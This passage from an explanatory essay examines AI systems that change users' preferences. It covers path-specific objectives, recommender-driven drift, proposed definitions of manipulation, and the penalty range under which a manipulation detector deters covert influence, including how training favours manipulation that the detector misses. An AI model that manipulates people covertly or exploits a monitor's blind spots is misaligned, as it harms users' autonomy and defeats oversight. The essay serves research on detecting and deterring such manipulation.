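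An AI scored this way can also adapt to preferences that have already changed while placing no value on changing them, which partly escapes the dilemma. If the designer holds Derek's preferences at their present values, the AI pushes him into poetry while he is ambitious and stops once he hates it, as the replanning AI did. Using a forecast of his natural preferences instead can do worse. Carroll and colleagues calculate that an AI that replans under natural shifts reward and looks more than one step ahead keeps pushing Derek even when he is unhappy. This is presumably because he would become ambitious again if left alone.

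### Harm without an incentive

Removing the incentive to manipulate makes an AI safe only if the AI's unintended effects are unlikely to be bad. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls this condition stability and illustrates it with a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but not if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. The paper suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand influences from many directions. It acknowledges that stability seems hard to prove, although one counterexample can disprove it.

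The paper's simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. Ordinary training encourages predictable users to use the platform more and to develop still more predictable tastes. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it, and they didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones cause more because they repeatedly show people what they already like.

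This drift is a by-product of the AI doing its job well. The path-specific score leaves out an action's effect on later preferences, so even a small gain, measured by the assumed preferences, still outweighs any later loss, as it did under the initial-reward objective. The paper's example is a user who finds radicalising content the most interesting. The AI would show that content as readily as if it had no effect on the user's views.

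The path-specific score is also hard to estimate. It describes an Alice who experiences all of the AI's actions but keeps the preferences she would have had after the default action. Experiments alone can't measure this over more than one step, so a designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

### Penalising manipulative means

None of these objectives depends on the methods the AI uses to change people. A designer could address this directly by rewarding the satisfaction of later selves but deducting P points whenever a detector flags manipulation by the AI. With a perfect detector and a large enough P, the AI would still gain by influencing people, but only by legitimate means.

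The detector would need a definition of manipulation. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues discuss four elements that a definition might include.

| Element | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person raises the AI's score in training | An AI may not act on an incentive, or may manipulate someone by chance without one |
| Intent | The AI can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
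| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change them | People often don't understand the system, and asking them can bias their answers |
| Harm | The person is worse off than if the AI had not acted | Someone has to choose a baseline and decide which changes are bad |

Including harm in the definition of manipulation would bring back the question of which preference changes count as losses, but leaving it out makes the definition very broad. Some researchers treat all intentional influence as manipulative, but that would count the maths tutor as a manipulator.

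Intent is closer to what people usually mean by manipulation. One possible test for it is to change how an AI's actions affect a person and see whether the AI adapts to keep its influence. But a definition that requires intent leaves out by-products, such as Derek's unhappiness, which his AI doesn't need for its score. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we could instead attribute intent to an AI based on its designers' aims or the AI's foreseeable effects, as in negligence. Foreseeable effects would include Derek's unhappiness, but a designer would again have to decide what counts as harm.

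*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy but gives guilt trips as a counterexample, since a person can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. Checking for false statements can also miss manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who keeps another person off a plane by telling them about real crashes.

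They also argue that an influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person meaningfully agrees to it and coercion if not. By this standard, Alice's assistant is persuading her when it begins to encourage her. If she later tells it to stop and it continues, whether it is persuading or coercing her depends on whether her earlier agreement still counts. A definition based on consent therefore has to specify which self can consent.

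### What an imperfect detector can do

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues found no consensus definition of manipulation and no reliable tools for measuring it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses shifts in users' beliefs to test whether a warning interface can counter a manipulative AI. It builds on a finding that agents with hidden incentives can measurably change people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. Belief shift is a sensible measure when researchers know the AI is manipulating people because they gave it a hidden aim. Outside such an experiment, belief shift alone can't identify manipulation, because good arguments also change beliefs.

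A designer would need to know how often the detector makes each kind of mistake. Suppose honest influence is worth B points to the AI, manipulation is worth a larger amount M, and doing nothing is worth 0. The detector flags manipulation with probability q and wrongly flags honest influence with a lower probability f. The AI prefers honest influence to both alternatives only if

$$\frac{M-B}{q-f}<P<\frac{B}{f}$$

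The penalty P must be high enough to make honest influence better for the AI than manipulation, but low enough to make it better than doing nothing. Suppose manipulation gains the AI 20 points (M) and honest influence gains it 5 (B). If the detector catches 80% of manipulation and wrongly flags 10% of honest influence, any P between about 21 and 50 works. If it wrongly flags 30%, P would have to be both above 30 and below about 17, so any penalty high enough to deter manipulation would also deter honest influence.

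A detector that passes this test before training may fail it afterwards. An AI in training tries many ways of influencing people, and the manipulative methods that the detector misses earn the most points, so training favours them. If the detector then catches only 30% of manipulation instead of 80%, and still wrongly flags 10% of honest influence, P would have to be both above 75 and below 50, which is impossible.
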